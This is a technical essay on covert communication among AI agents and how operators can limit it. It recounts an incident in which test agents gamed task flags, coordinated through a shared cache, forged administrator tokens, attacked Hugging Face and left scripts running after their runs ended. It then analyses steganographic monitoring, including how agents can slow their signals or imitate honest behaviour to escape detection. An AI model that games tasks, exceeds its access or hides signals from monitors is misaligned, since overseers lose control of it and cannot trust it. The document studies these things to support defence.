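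Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The board's founder, which called itself PHASEONE10841, was stuck on an impossible task when it found that it could create folders in the cache whose names other agents could read. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it posted a request for help as a folder name.

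Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had quickly worked out how to calculate their flags without solving the tasks, but wrongly believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about this scorer.

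The cache could store far more than a handover note. Agents split their files into about 970,000 fragments. If each fragment held 100 characters, fewer than in METR's examples, and each character carried six bits, the fragments held about 580 million bits in total. Averaged over the five days, that is about 1,300 bits per second for all the agents together, 13 times the rate the Orange Book called high. The incident therefore can't show whether a strict rate limit would have worked, but it does show what happened to the agents' progress when their memory or their runs ended.

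### Resets that left the board intact

Some of the agents' containers reset unexpectedly, in waves. The first wave came late on 9 July, and two larger ones followed during the night of 10 to 11 July. A reset returned an agent's working memory to an earlier state, but the messages the agent had posted stayed on the board.

METR tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors and found that two came from an agent that had lost the relevant memory in a reset. The agent later noted in its reasoning that it was seeing messages from itself that it didn't remember sending. Some agents began saving copies of their notes to the board so they could recover them after a reset.

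Agents reported resets to each other and tried to predict them. One built a program that posted a regular signal to the board, so that the others could see when it stopped. Another inferred a regular interval from the two large waves and persuaded some agents to hurry their plans, but no wave came at the predicted time. Irregular resets could frustrate such planning, but they wouldn't help much against agents that continually save their notes elsewhere.

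Traffic on the board peaked on 11 July, just after the two largest waves. This doesn't prove that resets had no effect, because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July and the resets were mild. METR estimates that they wiped out only 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the board. Complete and frequent wipes would have disrupted the agents more, but the agents could still have read the board.

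The resets also deleted parts of OpenAI's transcripts of what the agents had done, which investigators later needed, but the agents kept their messages. An operator who uses resets for security should store logs where a reset can't affect them.

### Progress that outlasted the agents

About ten hours after the founder's first message, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget asked the founder for its notes. The founder posted them as encoded files, reasoning that the new agent could take over the research. The new agent learned from the notes that the founder had already inspected one piece of source code, so it skipped that step. It then organized hundreds of agents and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work traceable to it.

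To prevent coordination, rate limits would have to stop handovers like this one. The successor began with no memory of the founder's work but didn't have to repeat it.

Agents that found the board during the attack also joined in very quickly, and METR often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed to lack essential context. METR suggests this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, the incident supports the experimental evidence that copies of one model sometimes need very little set-up.

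Some agents arranged to send information after their runs had ended. An agent stopped when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't watch the scorer. Some therefore left behind small scripts that would post a message to the board if a program opened the file containing the flag. On 11 July one of these scripts revealed the start of the command that ran the scorer, and later agents used this to design better scripts. An operator who ends an instance therefore also has to stop any programs it has left running, or they can keep sending messages.

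An agent that left a script could help other agents but not itself, and a faulty script could make that agent fail the task. In its reasoning, one agent called leaving a script altruistic. This is a problem for designs like Armstrong and O'Rorke's sequence of oracles, which relies on an oracle having nothing to gain from what its successors do, because agents may help their successors even when they gain nothing. Not all of the agents accepted the risk, and the one that first proposed the scripts deleted its own shortly before submitting its answer.

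The longest handover spanned six days and two different models. On 13 July, agents obtained a key that let them create administrator credentials for Artifactory. On 19 July, agents running another internal model in a separate test found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the cache, and used them to regain administrator access.

### What happened when many runs ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them, because it did not see them discussing a time when many would run out of budget. All eleven agents that METR classed as the most important coordinators of the attack were gone by early that day. Activity on the board then fell sharply.

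This is the best evidence from the incident that limiting agents' lifetimes can disrupt coordination. However, METR also attributes the decline to the lack of useful findings about the scorer, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the agents still running. It is unclear from the incident how much of the decline each cause explains.

After traffic fell, the agents' notes, tools and stolen credentials were still on the board, and the remaining agents kept working. According to OpenAI's timeline, they copied private source code from Hugging Face early on 13 July, nearly a day after the mass exit. Later that morning some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, so that others could check who had sent an instruction. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted keys for this purpose and sent 429 signed messages. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the same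 method.

The mass exit also differed from rotation because ending the runs removed most of the agents doing the work without replacing them. Under rotation, replacements could have read everything on the board and, given how quickly earlier newcomers joined in, would probably have continued the project.

### An accidental test of clearing the board

OpenAI had already wiped one message board before PHASEONE10841 started the next. During training in May, agents had begun leaving each other notes in an earlier installation of Artifactory. By 4 July their activity had overloaded it, and on 6 July OpenAI replaced it with a new one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the loss of the old messages as a side effect of the replacement. The people leading the response had not understood the board's significance.

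Testing resumed on 7 July. By 17:00 UTC the next day, about 20 hours after the first agents in METR's data had started, some agents were exchanging messages through the new installation. Clearing the shared store had removed the old notes but hadn't stopped agents from finding a new way to write to it.

Training may have made this easier. OpenAI says that the research model trained while the first board existed, and that this training in rare cases reinforced the use of improvised channels. The new agents could therefore have kept a tendency to look for such channels even though the old messages were gone. Testing this would require a similar model that had never encountered a message board.

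An operator who relies on clearing a shared store therefore has to clear it often enough that no scheme can finish in between. The operator also has to find every store. Agents passed information through an outside service, datasets on Hugging Face and other parts of Artifactory. When OpenAI responded on 20 July, it disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

### How far the evidence applies to slow channels

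The founder's first message had 47 characters, or 376 bits at 8 bits per character. At one bit per hour, it would have taken almost 16 days to send, although compression could have shortened this considerably. Sending the large files would have been impractical. A strict rate limit could therefore have prevented much of this project, even with a permanent board.

How quickly agents joined is also a poor guide to covert channels, because the messages were readable text in a list that other agents were already inspecting. Agents would probably take longer to notice and interpret a faint signal in a machine's load.

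But a slow channel could still have carried some of the important messages. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A message that short can get an agent to act when the plan is already on the board.

METR's evidence has gaps too. Its roughly 1,300 transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, and some end early. For commercial reasons, OpenAI withheld details of how often the resets happened and how they worked. METR didn't consider these details important for understanding the incident, but they would help estimate how much progress an agent lost at each reset.

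The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data, even though copies of it had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the model's analysis and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. The finding that messages outlasted resets is fairly secure, because the messages were still on the board. Claims about why agents acted as they did, or how much one coordinator influenced the rest, depend more on the model's interpretation.

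### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most direct remedy was to remove Artifactory from the research environment where the agents ran. It also stopped using the research model, and OpenAI (2026) says it encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. These steps dealt with the notes the agents had stored and any habits in the model's weights.

The new rules require high-risk agents to run in isolated virtual machines with two independent layers of network restrictions. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still use. Some agents may still fetch web pages through a shared cache when their work requires it. If they can influence what the cache stores, they could use it as another message board. OpenAI's published plan doesn't include a schedule for clearing shared services or a limit on how much agents can write to them.

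Instead, OpenAI is relying more on monitoring and training. It says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI is also training models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will keep looking for holes.

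After a shared store is removed, agents can still use other channels, such as the processor that OpenAI's test agents used in October. But a processor's cache normally holds data only briefly, so a long message sent that way has to arrive before the agents are reset, unless they can save the pieces somewhere else.

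## When regular renewal keeps small leaks from adding up

An operator who can't stop agents from saving the pieces of a message can instead make the pieces worthless before the agents have them all. Cryptographers have proved that this can protect a secret indefinitely, even against attackers who never forget anything, so that the carry-over, M, has no limit. The method caps how much can leak in each period and replaces the leaking information when the period ends. These proofs are the best theoretical support for the prevention claim, but they cover only some of what agents might want to tell each other.

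### Splitting a secret and splitting it again

*Secret sharing* divides a secret among several machines so that a chosen number of them can recover it, while any smaller number learn nothing. In Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme, the secret is the height of a curve at x = 0, and each machine holds the curve's height at a different point. When the curve is a parabola, any three machines can recover the secret, because three points determine a parabola. A thief with only two points learns nothing about the secret, because a parabola can be drawn through them for every possible value.

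Suppose any three of five machines must be able to recover the secret 7. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The dealer picks the curve

f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

with random second and third coefficients, and gives machines 1 to 5 the heights 1, 10, 1, 7 and 6. The first three machines can recover the secret as 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). This comes to 3 − 30 + 1 = −26, which equals 7 modulo 11.

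If a secret is split so that any three shares reveal it, a thief with two shares learns nothing about it but can recover it after stealing a third, even if that takes years. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) considers an attacker who moves between machines and may eventually infect all of them, but never more than a fixed fraction at once. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited* (Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues) credits that paper with the first *proactive* secret sharing scheme, in which the machines regularly replace their shares without changing the secret. *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) presents an efficient version.

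To renew the shares, the machines jointly generate a random curve whose height at x = 0 is zero. Each machine adds that curve's height at its own point to its share. If the random curve is 5x + 4x², the new curve is 7 + 8x + 6x², whose height at x = 0 is still the secret, 7. The table shows what happens if a thief steals two shares in each period.

| Machine | Share in period 1 | Added at renewal | Share in period 2 |
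|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (stolen) | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 (stolen) | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 8 (stolen) |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 (stolen) |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 10 |

The thief now has four shares, which would be more than enough if they all lay on one curve, but two lie on the old curve and two on the new one. Combining the old 1 and 10 with the new 8 gives 3 − 30 + 8 = −19, which equals 3 modulo 11 and is the wrong answer. No other formula would do better, because each of the 11 possible secrets fits all four stolen numbers in exactly one way. After 100 periods the thief would have 200 shares and still know nothing about the secret.

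In this example, the rate limit applies to break-ins instead of bits. A thief who steals one share every four days has three by day 12 if nobody renews them, so the limit only delays the theft. With weekly renewal, the thief never gets more than two in any one period, which isn't enough to recover the secret. Herzberg and colleagues describe a secret that must last five years. Renewing the shares weekly cuts the time a thief has to steal enough of them from five years to one week.

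Renewal works only if the machines erase their old shares and the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines in any period. A machine that the attacker controls during the renewal counts toward that limit in both periods, because the attacker can see what the machine adds to its share. An attacker who stays in machine 2 throughout the renewal can therefore take only one other share in the second period.

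### Leaks from a key that keeps changing

Proactive secret sharing assumes that an attacker takes whole shares from some machines and nothing from the rest, but a covert channel may leak a little from every machine. Two 2010 papers address this kind of leak: *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket*, by Brakerski, Kalai and colleagues, and *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks*, by Dodis, Haralambiev and colleagues. Both let the attacker learn the answer to any question about a device's whole secret key, up to a fixed number of bits per period. Within that limit, the proofs hold even if the leak is deliberate and reveals the most useful bits.

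In these systems, many different secret keys work with the same public key. At the end of each period, the device uses fresh random numbers to turn its secret key into another of these, then erases the old one. Nobody else has to change anything. Brakerski and colleagues built one encryption scheme that tolerates a leak of nearly half the key in every period, and another that tolerates a leak of nearly all of it but relies on a less standard mathematical assumption. If 4,000 bits of a 10,000-bit key leak in each period, the attacker has 400,000 bits after 100 periods, forty times the length of the key, and still can't break the system.

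Earlier proofs measured how much of the key the attacker still didn't know, an approach that fails once the total leak is longer than the key. Dodis and colleagues instead imagine two kinds of secret key, good and bad, which both pass every check. An attacker who sees a limited leak from one key can't tell which kind it is. Real devices use only good keys, but the proof replaces them with bad ones, one period at a time. Since the attacker can't notice any single replacement, their chance of producing a good key hardly changes. Once every key has been replaced, the attacker sees leaks only from bad keys, which don't help them make a good one, so their chance must have been negligible from the start. Because the argument examines one period at a time, it doesn't depend on the total leak.

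The limit within each period is essential because, as Dodis and colleagues note, an attacker who learns the whole key for any one period necessarily breaks the system.

### Secrets too large to leak

A defender can also make the secret larger instead of renewing it. In *Leakage Resilience and the Bounded Retrieval Model*, Alwen, Dodis and Wichs survey systems whose secret is longer than the total an attacker can extract during the system's lifetime. These systems satisfy the inequality C × L < B, with L as the lifetime of the secret instead of the agent.

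Such a secret doesn't need to be very large if the channel is slow. At one bit per hour, a channel leaks about 11 kilobytes in ten years, and a one-megabyte secret would take more than 900 years to leak. At one bit per second, the rate the Orange Book accepted in most settings, a channel leaks about 39 megabytes in ten years, which is still easy to store.

The main difficulty is using a huge secret efficiently, and the bounded-retrieval model requires that honest users read only a small part of it at a time. For example, a server could ask for 128 bits from randomly chosen positions. A thief who has copied half the secret and guesses the rest would answer all 128 correctly about once in 10¹⁶ attempts. An agent without the secret could ask an accomplice for the missing bits, but at one bit per hour this takes days, so the server can prevent this by requiring a prompt answer.

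Cash, Ding and colleagues point out in *Intrusion-Resilient Key Exchange in the Bounded Retrieval Model* that even a very long secret key becomes useless after too many break-ins. They suggest that its two holders occasionally agree on a new short key, stretch it to the length of the old one, and mix the result with the old key.

### Renewing the allowance but not the secret

Renewal does not help if the defender renews only the limit. Apple's use of *differential privacy* is an example. This method adds random noise to data so that nobody can learn much about any one person. A number called the privacy loss measures the remaining risk, and it can add up across separate reports.

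Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, found that each report had a privacy loss of only 1 or 2. But the software allowed a loss of up to 16 across four kinds of data and renewed that allowance every day. The permitted total therefore reached 480 after 30 days and kept rising, while the habits the data described might hardly have changed. Apple had said that it stored no identifiers and periodically deleted the data from its servers, which would limit carry-over by making it harder to combine reports from different days.

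An operator who allows agents 24 covert bits a day has the same problem if the agents want to pass on a fact that will still be true tomorrow, because they can send more of it then.

### Whether the proofs apply to agents

The proofs that rely on renewal require that old information becomes worthless after each renewal, that the renewal itself leaks very little, and that the leak within each period stays below its limit. An operator can meet all three conditions with randomly generated access credentials, if they are set up carefully.

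**Making old information worthless.** The earlier example gave each new instance a different 128-bit credential. If the operator instead replaces the credential every day, a channel of one bit per hour delivers at most 24 bits of each version. The receiving agent can save every bit in a file and still never have a working credential. The condition is

C × P < B,

where P is the time between renewals. As before, the total has to be well below B. The operator doesn't have to reset the agents or clear their notes, but every service that accepts the credential has to reject the old versions.

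The continual-leakage schemes work less well for untrustworthy agents, because the public key never changes and old secret keys still work. Brakerski and colleagues assume that the device erases its old keys, since an attacker could otherwise extract the first one over time. An agent that had copied a 10,000-bit key into its notes could leak it in about 14 months at one bit per hour, however often the operator renewed the key. This method therefore depends on the agents forgetting, as the original prevention claim does.

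Proactive secret sharing has a similar weakness when too many of the holders are disloyal. Suppose five copies of one model hold shares of a fixed 128-bit key, and three of them would collude. In a version of Shamir's method that does arithmetic directly on strings of bits, each of the three can compute a string from its own share so that adding the three strings bit by bit gives the key. One agent therefore needs only one bit from each of the other two to learn one bit of the key. The shares change the next day, but one bit from each accomplice is still enough to learn the next bit of the key. If each accomplice can send one bit per hour, the agent has the whole key in 128 hours despite the renewals.

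Ostrovsky and Yung assume that defenders can find infected machines as fast as the attacker infects new ones, and Herzberg and colleagues assume that a reboot can remove the attacker. But restarting a model with the same weights doesn't remove a tendency it learned in training. If all the holders of the key shares are copies of one model, they may all be compromised from the start. An operator who can't rule this out needs to replace the key as well as the shares.

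Dachman-Soled, Gordon and colleagues explain in *Leakage-Resilient Public-Key Encryption from Obfuscation* why each new key must depend on fresh random numbers. If a fixed rule produces each key from the last, an attacker can pick a future key and extract it a little at a time.

Agents could do the same if they knew the rule behind their credentials. Suppose the credential changes with every eight-hour shift. During the first shift, the sender calculates the credential for the seventeenth and passes on its first eight bits. Each successor calculates the same credential and passes on the next eight bits. After 16 shifts the receiver has all 128 bits, just as the credential comes into use. If the operator draws each credential at random, nobody can calculate it in advance.

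Cryptographers have also found leaks during renewal hard to handle. Brakerski and colleagues could allow only a very small leak during renewal, which counts towards the limits for both neighbouring periods. The best scheme that allowed larger ones tolerated about 1/258 of the secret information per period, until Dachman-Soled and colleagues raised this to nearly a quarter, but only under strong assumptions about hiding how a program works. In *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes*, Nikov, Nikova and Preneel (2007) found attacks on the renewal step of some secret sharing schemes.

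OpenAI's agents broke a renewal step in practice. On 26 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, they found a flaw in the part of Artifactory that refreshes access tokens. According to OpenAI, an agent submitted a genuine refresh token together with a forged administrator token. The forged token's signature was invalid, but the service returned a validly signed administrator token, so the agents didn't need to steal an administrator's credential.

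**Staying below the limit in each period.** Leakage can exceed the limit if there is an unknown channel, a burst, or a period that lasts longer than the operator thinks. Suppose the operator replaces a 128-bit credential every 100 hours but lets the old one work for another 30 hours so that jobs in progress don't fail. The agents then have 130 hours to pass it on, which is enough time to send all 128 bits at one bit per hour.

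If the limit fails once, the damage can last well beyond that period. After the agents obtained the administrator token in June, one of them used it to create a permanent user account. Replacing the token would have left that account in place. Renewal therefore also has to cover anything a stolen credential can create, including accounts, further credentials and programs that keep running.

### What an operator can and can't renew

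Besides credentials, an operator can renew task assignments and the identities of possible partners. Suppose a scheme depends on knowing which of 1,024 agents will review a certain change, which takes ten bits to send. If the channel carries one bit per hour, randomly reassigning reviewers every day is too slow, because the agents can send all ten bits in ten hours. Reassigning them every eight hours still lets eight bits through, which leaves four candidates, while reassigning them every hour leaves 512. But hourly reassignment wastes work if reviews take longer than an hour, and something the reviewer writes may reveal its identity anyway.

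Changing agents' names and addresses can also raise the set-up overhead, S, because the agents have to find their partners again. This is less useful when the agents are copies of the same model.

Facts are harder to protect through renewal than secret keys are. *Storing Secrets on Continually Leaky Devices* (Dodis, Lewko and colleagues, 2011) shows that a fixed message can't stay completely secret on a single leaky device that can read it, because even a one-bit leak can reveal the message's first bit. The 2010 schemes avoid this problem because the secret key can keep changing, but a customer's medical history or a product's design can't change in this way.

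Dodis and colleagues found a way to protect a fixed message by dividing it between two devices. Each device renews its own part without contacting the other, and the message stays secret even if a constant fraction of each part leaks in every period. The proof requires that no single leak depends on both parts. An operator could store a fact this way, but an agent that has to reason about the fact needs to see all of it, and can then leak it.

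Keys are easier to keep from agents, because an agent can use a key without seeing it. Herzberg and colleagues mention systems in which several machines sign a document together without assembling the signing key. If ordinary programs hold the shares of the key and agents can only request signatures, the agents have no key to pass on.

An operator can sometimes make what agents know out of date, for example by repairing a software flaw they have found. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the paths the agents had exploited. This made much of their old knowledge useless, but within days other agents had found a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. Renewal doesn't remove agents' ability to find new flaws. It also doesn't change a habit in the model's weights, or a plan that each new copy can work out for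 itself.

An agent can also use each new credential itself. Suppose the operator renews a worker's credential every day, and a second agent wants the worker to delete a file. Passing on the credential would take 128 bits, but the second agent can request the deletion with a one-bit signal. Renewal prevents agents from collecting access over many days, but they can still ask for help from an agent that already has access, so the operator also has to limit what each agent can do alone.

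## How long a monitor must watch to notice a slow signal

Even if a rate limit only delays a scheme, the scheme can still fail if a monitor notices it in time. But a slower signal is also harder to detect, and if the agents take care to look honest, the monitor can lose more from having weaker evidence than it gains from having extra time.

### Telling signalling from honest behaviour

Suppose an honest agent sends 500 messages in an eight-hour lifetime and adds an optional remark about its progress to 10 per cent of them. A colluding agent adds roughly one extra remark an hour, in places where its partner knows to look. This can carry one bit an hour, and it raises the share of messages with a remark to about 11.4 per cent.

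No single message shows that this agent is colluding, because honest agents add remarks too. The monitor has to decide whether the whole record came from the probability distribution of an honest agent or that of a colluding one. It can flag an honest agent or miss a colluding one, and reducing one error on a given record increases the other.

For each message, the monitor can calculate how many times more likely a colluding agent is to send it than an honest one. The natural logarithm of that ratio measures the evidence in the message. Its average over a colluding agent's messages is the *divergence*, D, between the two distributions. In this example, D is about 0.001. Divergence adds up over independent observations, so n messages supply nD on average. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) uses this additive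 property.

An honest agent's record has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of ever looking 1,000 times likelier to come from a colluding agent. A monitor that accepts a false-alarm rate of α can therefore wait until the ratio reaches 1/α, which takes about

n ≈ ln(1/α) / D messages.

If α is one in 1,000 and D is 0.001, the monitor must watch about 6,900 messages, or nearly 14 lifetimes. The Chernoff–Stein lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no test can do much better on long records.

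Detection takes so long because, over a single lifetime, the expected difference between an honest agent and a colluding one is about the same size as the variation due to chance. The honest agent is expected to add 50 remarks in that time and the colluding one 57, while chance typically moves either total by about 7. Over 6,900 messages, the expected totals are about 690 and 785, and chance typically moves them by about 25.

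At this pace the monitor needs about 110 hours to detect the signal. A 64-bit scheme sending one bit an hour finishes at hour 64, when the monitor has only 4,000 messages. Raising the alarm by then would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 55. A ten-bit scheme at the same rate finishes at hour 10, when the monitor has less than a tenth of the evidence it needs.

False alarms also increase with the number of agents. A group of 142 agents can form about 10,000 pairs. If all of them are honest, an operator watching them gets about 10 false alarms per window at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, and about 180 at one in 55. If only one pair is colluding, the operator will mostly investigate innocent agents. A rate of one in 100,000 would reduce false alarms to one every ten windows, but the monitor would then need about 11,500 messages, or 23 lifetimes.

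These figures apply only if the habit to count is already known. A monitor that must test 1,000 possible habits, and still raise at most one false alarm per 1,000 honest pairs, needs about 13,800 messages.

### Why slowing down helps the agents

If the colluding agent adds half as many remarks, the shift away from 10 per cent halves, but the divergence falls to about a quarter. The monitor then needs four times as many messages to raise the alarm, and twice as many bits get through before it does. The table shows this for the same agent, with a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000.

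| Signalling rate | Time to an alarm | Bits sent by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per hour | 28 hours | 55 |
| 1 bit per hour | 110 hours | 110 |
| 0.5 bits per hour | 18 days | 221 |
| 0.1 bits per hour | 460 days | 1,105 |

On these averages, the monitor catches a 64-bit scheme that runs at two bits an hour but misses the same scheme at one. A rate limit that forces agents down from two bits an hour to one could therefore keep them from being caught, unless they were patient enough to slow down anyway.

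This also changes the earlier estimate that cutting the transfer rate to a tenth would leave a thief of model weights with almost no chance of success. That estimate is reasonable if the break-in leaves other traces, such as a stolen login. But if the extra traffic is the only sign, and the daily chance of discovery is proportional to the square of the rate, the slower transfer lowers that chance from 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The thief then has about a 79 per cent chance of escaping notice over the 116-day transfer, compared with 8 per cent for a transfer at full speed.

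The general result is the *square-root law*. If an agent uses m of its n messages to signal, the evidence per message is proportional to (m/n)², so the evidence in the whole record is proportional to

n × (m/n)² = m²/n.

This stays below a fixed level only if m grows no faster than √n, so a record four times as long can hide only twice as much.

Andrew Ker, a computer scientist at Oxford, developed the law for *steganography*, hiding messages in innocent-looking data such as images. In *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010), he dates his first proof to 2006 and describes later versions with more realistic assumptions. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) extends the argument to hiding data in a single object and reports experiments with three genuine hiding methods. According to Ker, the detectors of the time performed as the law predicts.

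Bash and colleagues proved a similar law for radio. A sender can reliably send a number of bits proportional to √n over n uses of a noisy channel while an eavesdropper does little better than guess whether anyone is transmitting. If the sender tries to make the number of bits grow faster than √n, either the eavesdropper eventually detects the transmission almost certainly or the receiver can't read the message reliably. The number of hidden bits per use tends to zero, so the long-run capacity is zero, even though the total number of hidden bits grows without limit.

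For agents that must stay hidden, the law replaces the delay formula t = B / C with a time proportional to B², so doubling the length of the message quadruples the wait. This supports the view that a slow message still arrives, but long messages take much longer to send than they would under t = B / C.

A deadline limits how much the agents can slow down. If the operator replaces a 128-bit credential every 100 hours, the colluding agent has to send at least 1.28 bits an hour. At that rate, the monitor needs about 67 hours on average to detect the signal, so it usually raises the alarm before the agent has sent the whole credential. In this case, monitoring and renewal together can stop the scheme even if the operator doesn't know C exactly, but the operator still needs a reliable estimate of D.

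### Why the monitor needs a longer memory than the agents

Under the square-root law, how much the agents can hide depends on how much of the record a monitor examines together. If it examines a million messages as one record, the agents can hide on the order of √1,000,000 = 1,000 units. If it examines them as 100 separate records of 10,000, the agents can hide 100 units in each, or 10,000 in all. In general, splitting a record into k equal parts lets the agents hide √k times as much.

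The size of a unit depends on the channel. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, work it out for a radio channel on which the monitor has already subtracted all the public traffic it can predict. If the remaining noise is as strong for the monitor as for the receiver, the hidden total is about

√δ × √n / ln 2 bits,

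where δ is the total divergence the sender allows itself. At δ = 0.005, the best possible test catches signalling at most 5 percentage points more often than it raises false alarms, and the total is about 0.1√n bits.

If each message works like one use of that radio channel, agents can hide about 2.3 bits in a 500-message lifetime. If the monitor starts afresh with every lifetime, they can pass 64 bits in about 28 lifetimes, or a little over nine days. If it keeps one continuous record, they need about 787 lifetimes, or almost nine months, to pass the same 64 bits and stay equally well hidden. The formula is less accurate for short records, but the difference between nine days and nine months is large enough to matter.

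The operator should keep the agents' memories short but retain the monitor's records across resets. A reset that also ends the monitoring window discards evidence as well as the agents' progress. If the agents' notes preserve the scheme while each new instance gets a clean record, replacing instances helps the agents. The monitor therefore has to track a job or role across successive instances.

Monitors may not currently detect slow signals well. According to *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, current methods largely miss a message spread over several sessions because their estimates restart at each session boundary. The paper proposes either linking an agent's sessions through a stable identifier and testing them together, or running a sequential test that carries weak evidence from one session to the next. The sequential test gathers more evidence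 but takes longer, so it may still detect a short scheme too late.

Pooling records is harder than adding up suspicion scores, because the monitor doesn't know where the agents have put the message. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006) shows that a sender often does better by hiding a message in only some of the available objects. Colluding agents might likewise signal in a few lifetimes and behave honestly in the rest. A monitor that looked only at long-run averages could miss a short burst, so it also needs to check shorter windows. In 2010 Ker listed how to pool evidence well as an open practical problem.

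*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion* also describes a "detection-capacity frontier", a covert rate below which a monitor that sees only the agents' outside behaviour can do no better than chance. Such a rate exists because agents that send less look more like honest ones. Detection is harder still for a monitor that sees only part of the traffic, since half of the messages give it at most about half of the evidence. Agents with tools are also harder to detect, because they can spread the same message over more kinds of behaviour and disturb each one less.

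The frontier is useful to an auditor because it gives the most information that agents could have passed unnoticed. But it varies with the monitor. Where the square-root law holds, the rate at which agents can communicate undetected falls as the monitor analyzes longer records as a whole. An operator who quotes such a rate should also state the length of the monitoring window.

### When the square-root law fails

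The square root law applies only if signalling changes the agents' observable behaviour. If colluding agents imitate honest behaviour perfectly, their messages give the monitor no evidence, and the amount they can hide grows in direct proportion to the number of messages. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) considers perfect hiding unlikely in complex media such as digital images, because neither side knows exactly what innocent data looks like. Perfect hiding may be easier for a language model, which produces the innocent messages itself and so can draw from the right distribution without having to describe it.

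The monitor also needs a baseline for normal behaviour. If honest agents add remarks to between 8 and 12 per cent of their messages depending on the job, then 11.4 per cent is within the normal range, and a longer log of the same job won't help. Ahmadi and colleagues note that in radio, uncertainty about background noise can let a sender transmit at a steady hidden rate. An operator of AI agents can reduce this uncertainty by comparing agents that do the same job.

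That comparison fails if every agent in it is already signalling. Ahmadi and colleagues mention that a sender may also achieve a steady hidden rate if it can shape the default behaviour the monitor compares it with. Agents could do this unintentionally if a habit from training makes every copy signal the same way from the first day.

In most versions of the law, the sender and receiver share a secret that the monitor lacks. Ker found that this secret must grow at least in proportion to the message. This could help an operator who fully resets the agents, because new copies would have to use a code that their weights make obvious. The operator has the same weights and can look for that code. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) reports that, for some channels, the parties need no secret if the receiver receives the signal more clearly than the monitor does.

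Some channels don't follow the law. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* cites work showing that timing in a queue can carry hidden data at a steady rate if the parties share a long enough secret key, which is relevant to agents that share a job queue. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises caution about claims that the law is universal, because other models of steganography also let the total amount of hidden data grow in proportion to the number of uses. The models differ mainly in what they assume a realistic hiding method can do. An operator should therefore use the law to plan how long a monitor watches, but not as a guaranteed limit on how much the agents have hidden.

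### What detectors have caught

Recent experiments on language models show both how much pooling can help and how imitation can defeat it. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read incident reports and write short messages routing each report to one of 16 destinations. The model also had to leak one private bit from each report. To do so, it wrote up to 16 ordinary replies and sent the first whose digital fingerprint ended in the right bit.

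The receiver recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds, and routing accuracy was 98.6 per cent, compared with 98.9 per cent for honest messages. Monitors that looked at structure, spelling patterns or how surprising the text was did no better than chance. When a monitor that knew the selection rule was given one honest and one leaking message, it ranked the leaking one as more suspicious 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With groups of 16 messages, this rose to 97.2 per cent.

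But 16 messages had already leaked 16 bits. At the preset alarm threshold, the monitor caught only 56 per cent of the leaking groups and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the honest ones. A scheme that needed ten bits would often have finished before anyone noticed.

Pandey and colleagues also prove, for a balanced version of this task, that the number of messages a monitor needs is inversely proportional to a measure of divergence per message, which depends on how much honest messages already reveal about the private fact. If the fact never influences honest agents' wording, a monitor cannot detect this way of leaking it from the messages and their destinations.

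A second sender matched the distribution of honest messages more closely. It still delivered the right bit in 97.7 per cent of rounds, but the informed monitor's score on groups of 16 fell to 54 per cent. The method is easier to detect when the same private fact comes up in every round, because a monitor that knows the code soon notices the bit repeating. Cryptographic results also describe hidden exchanges that no efficient observer can distinguish from honest ones.

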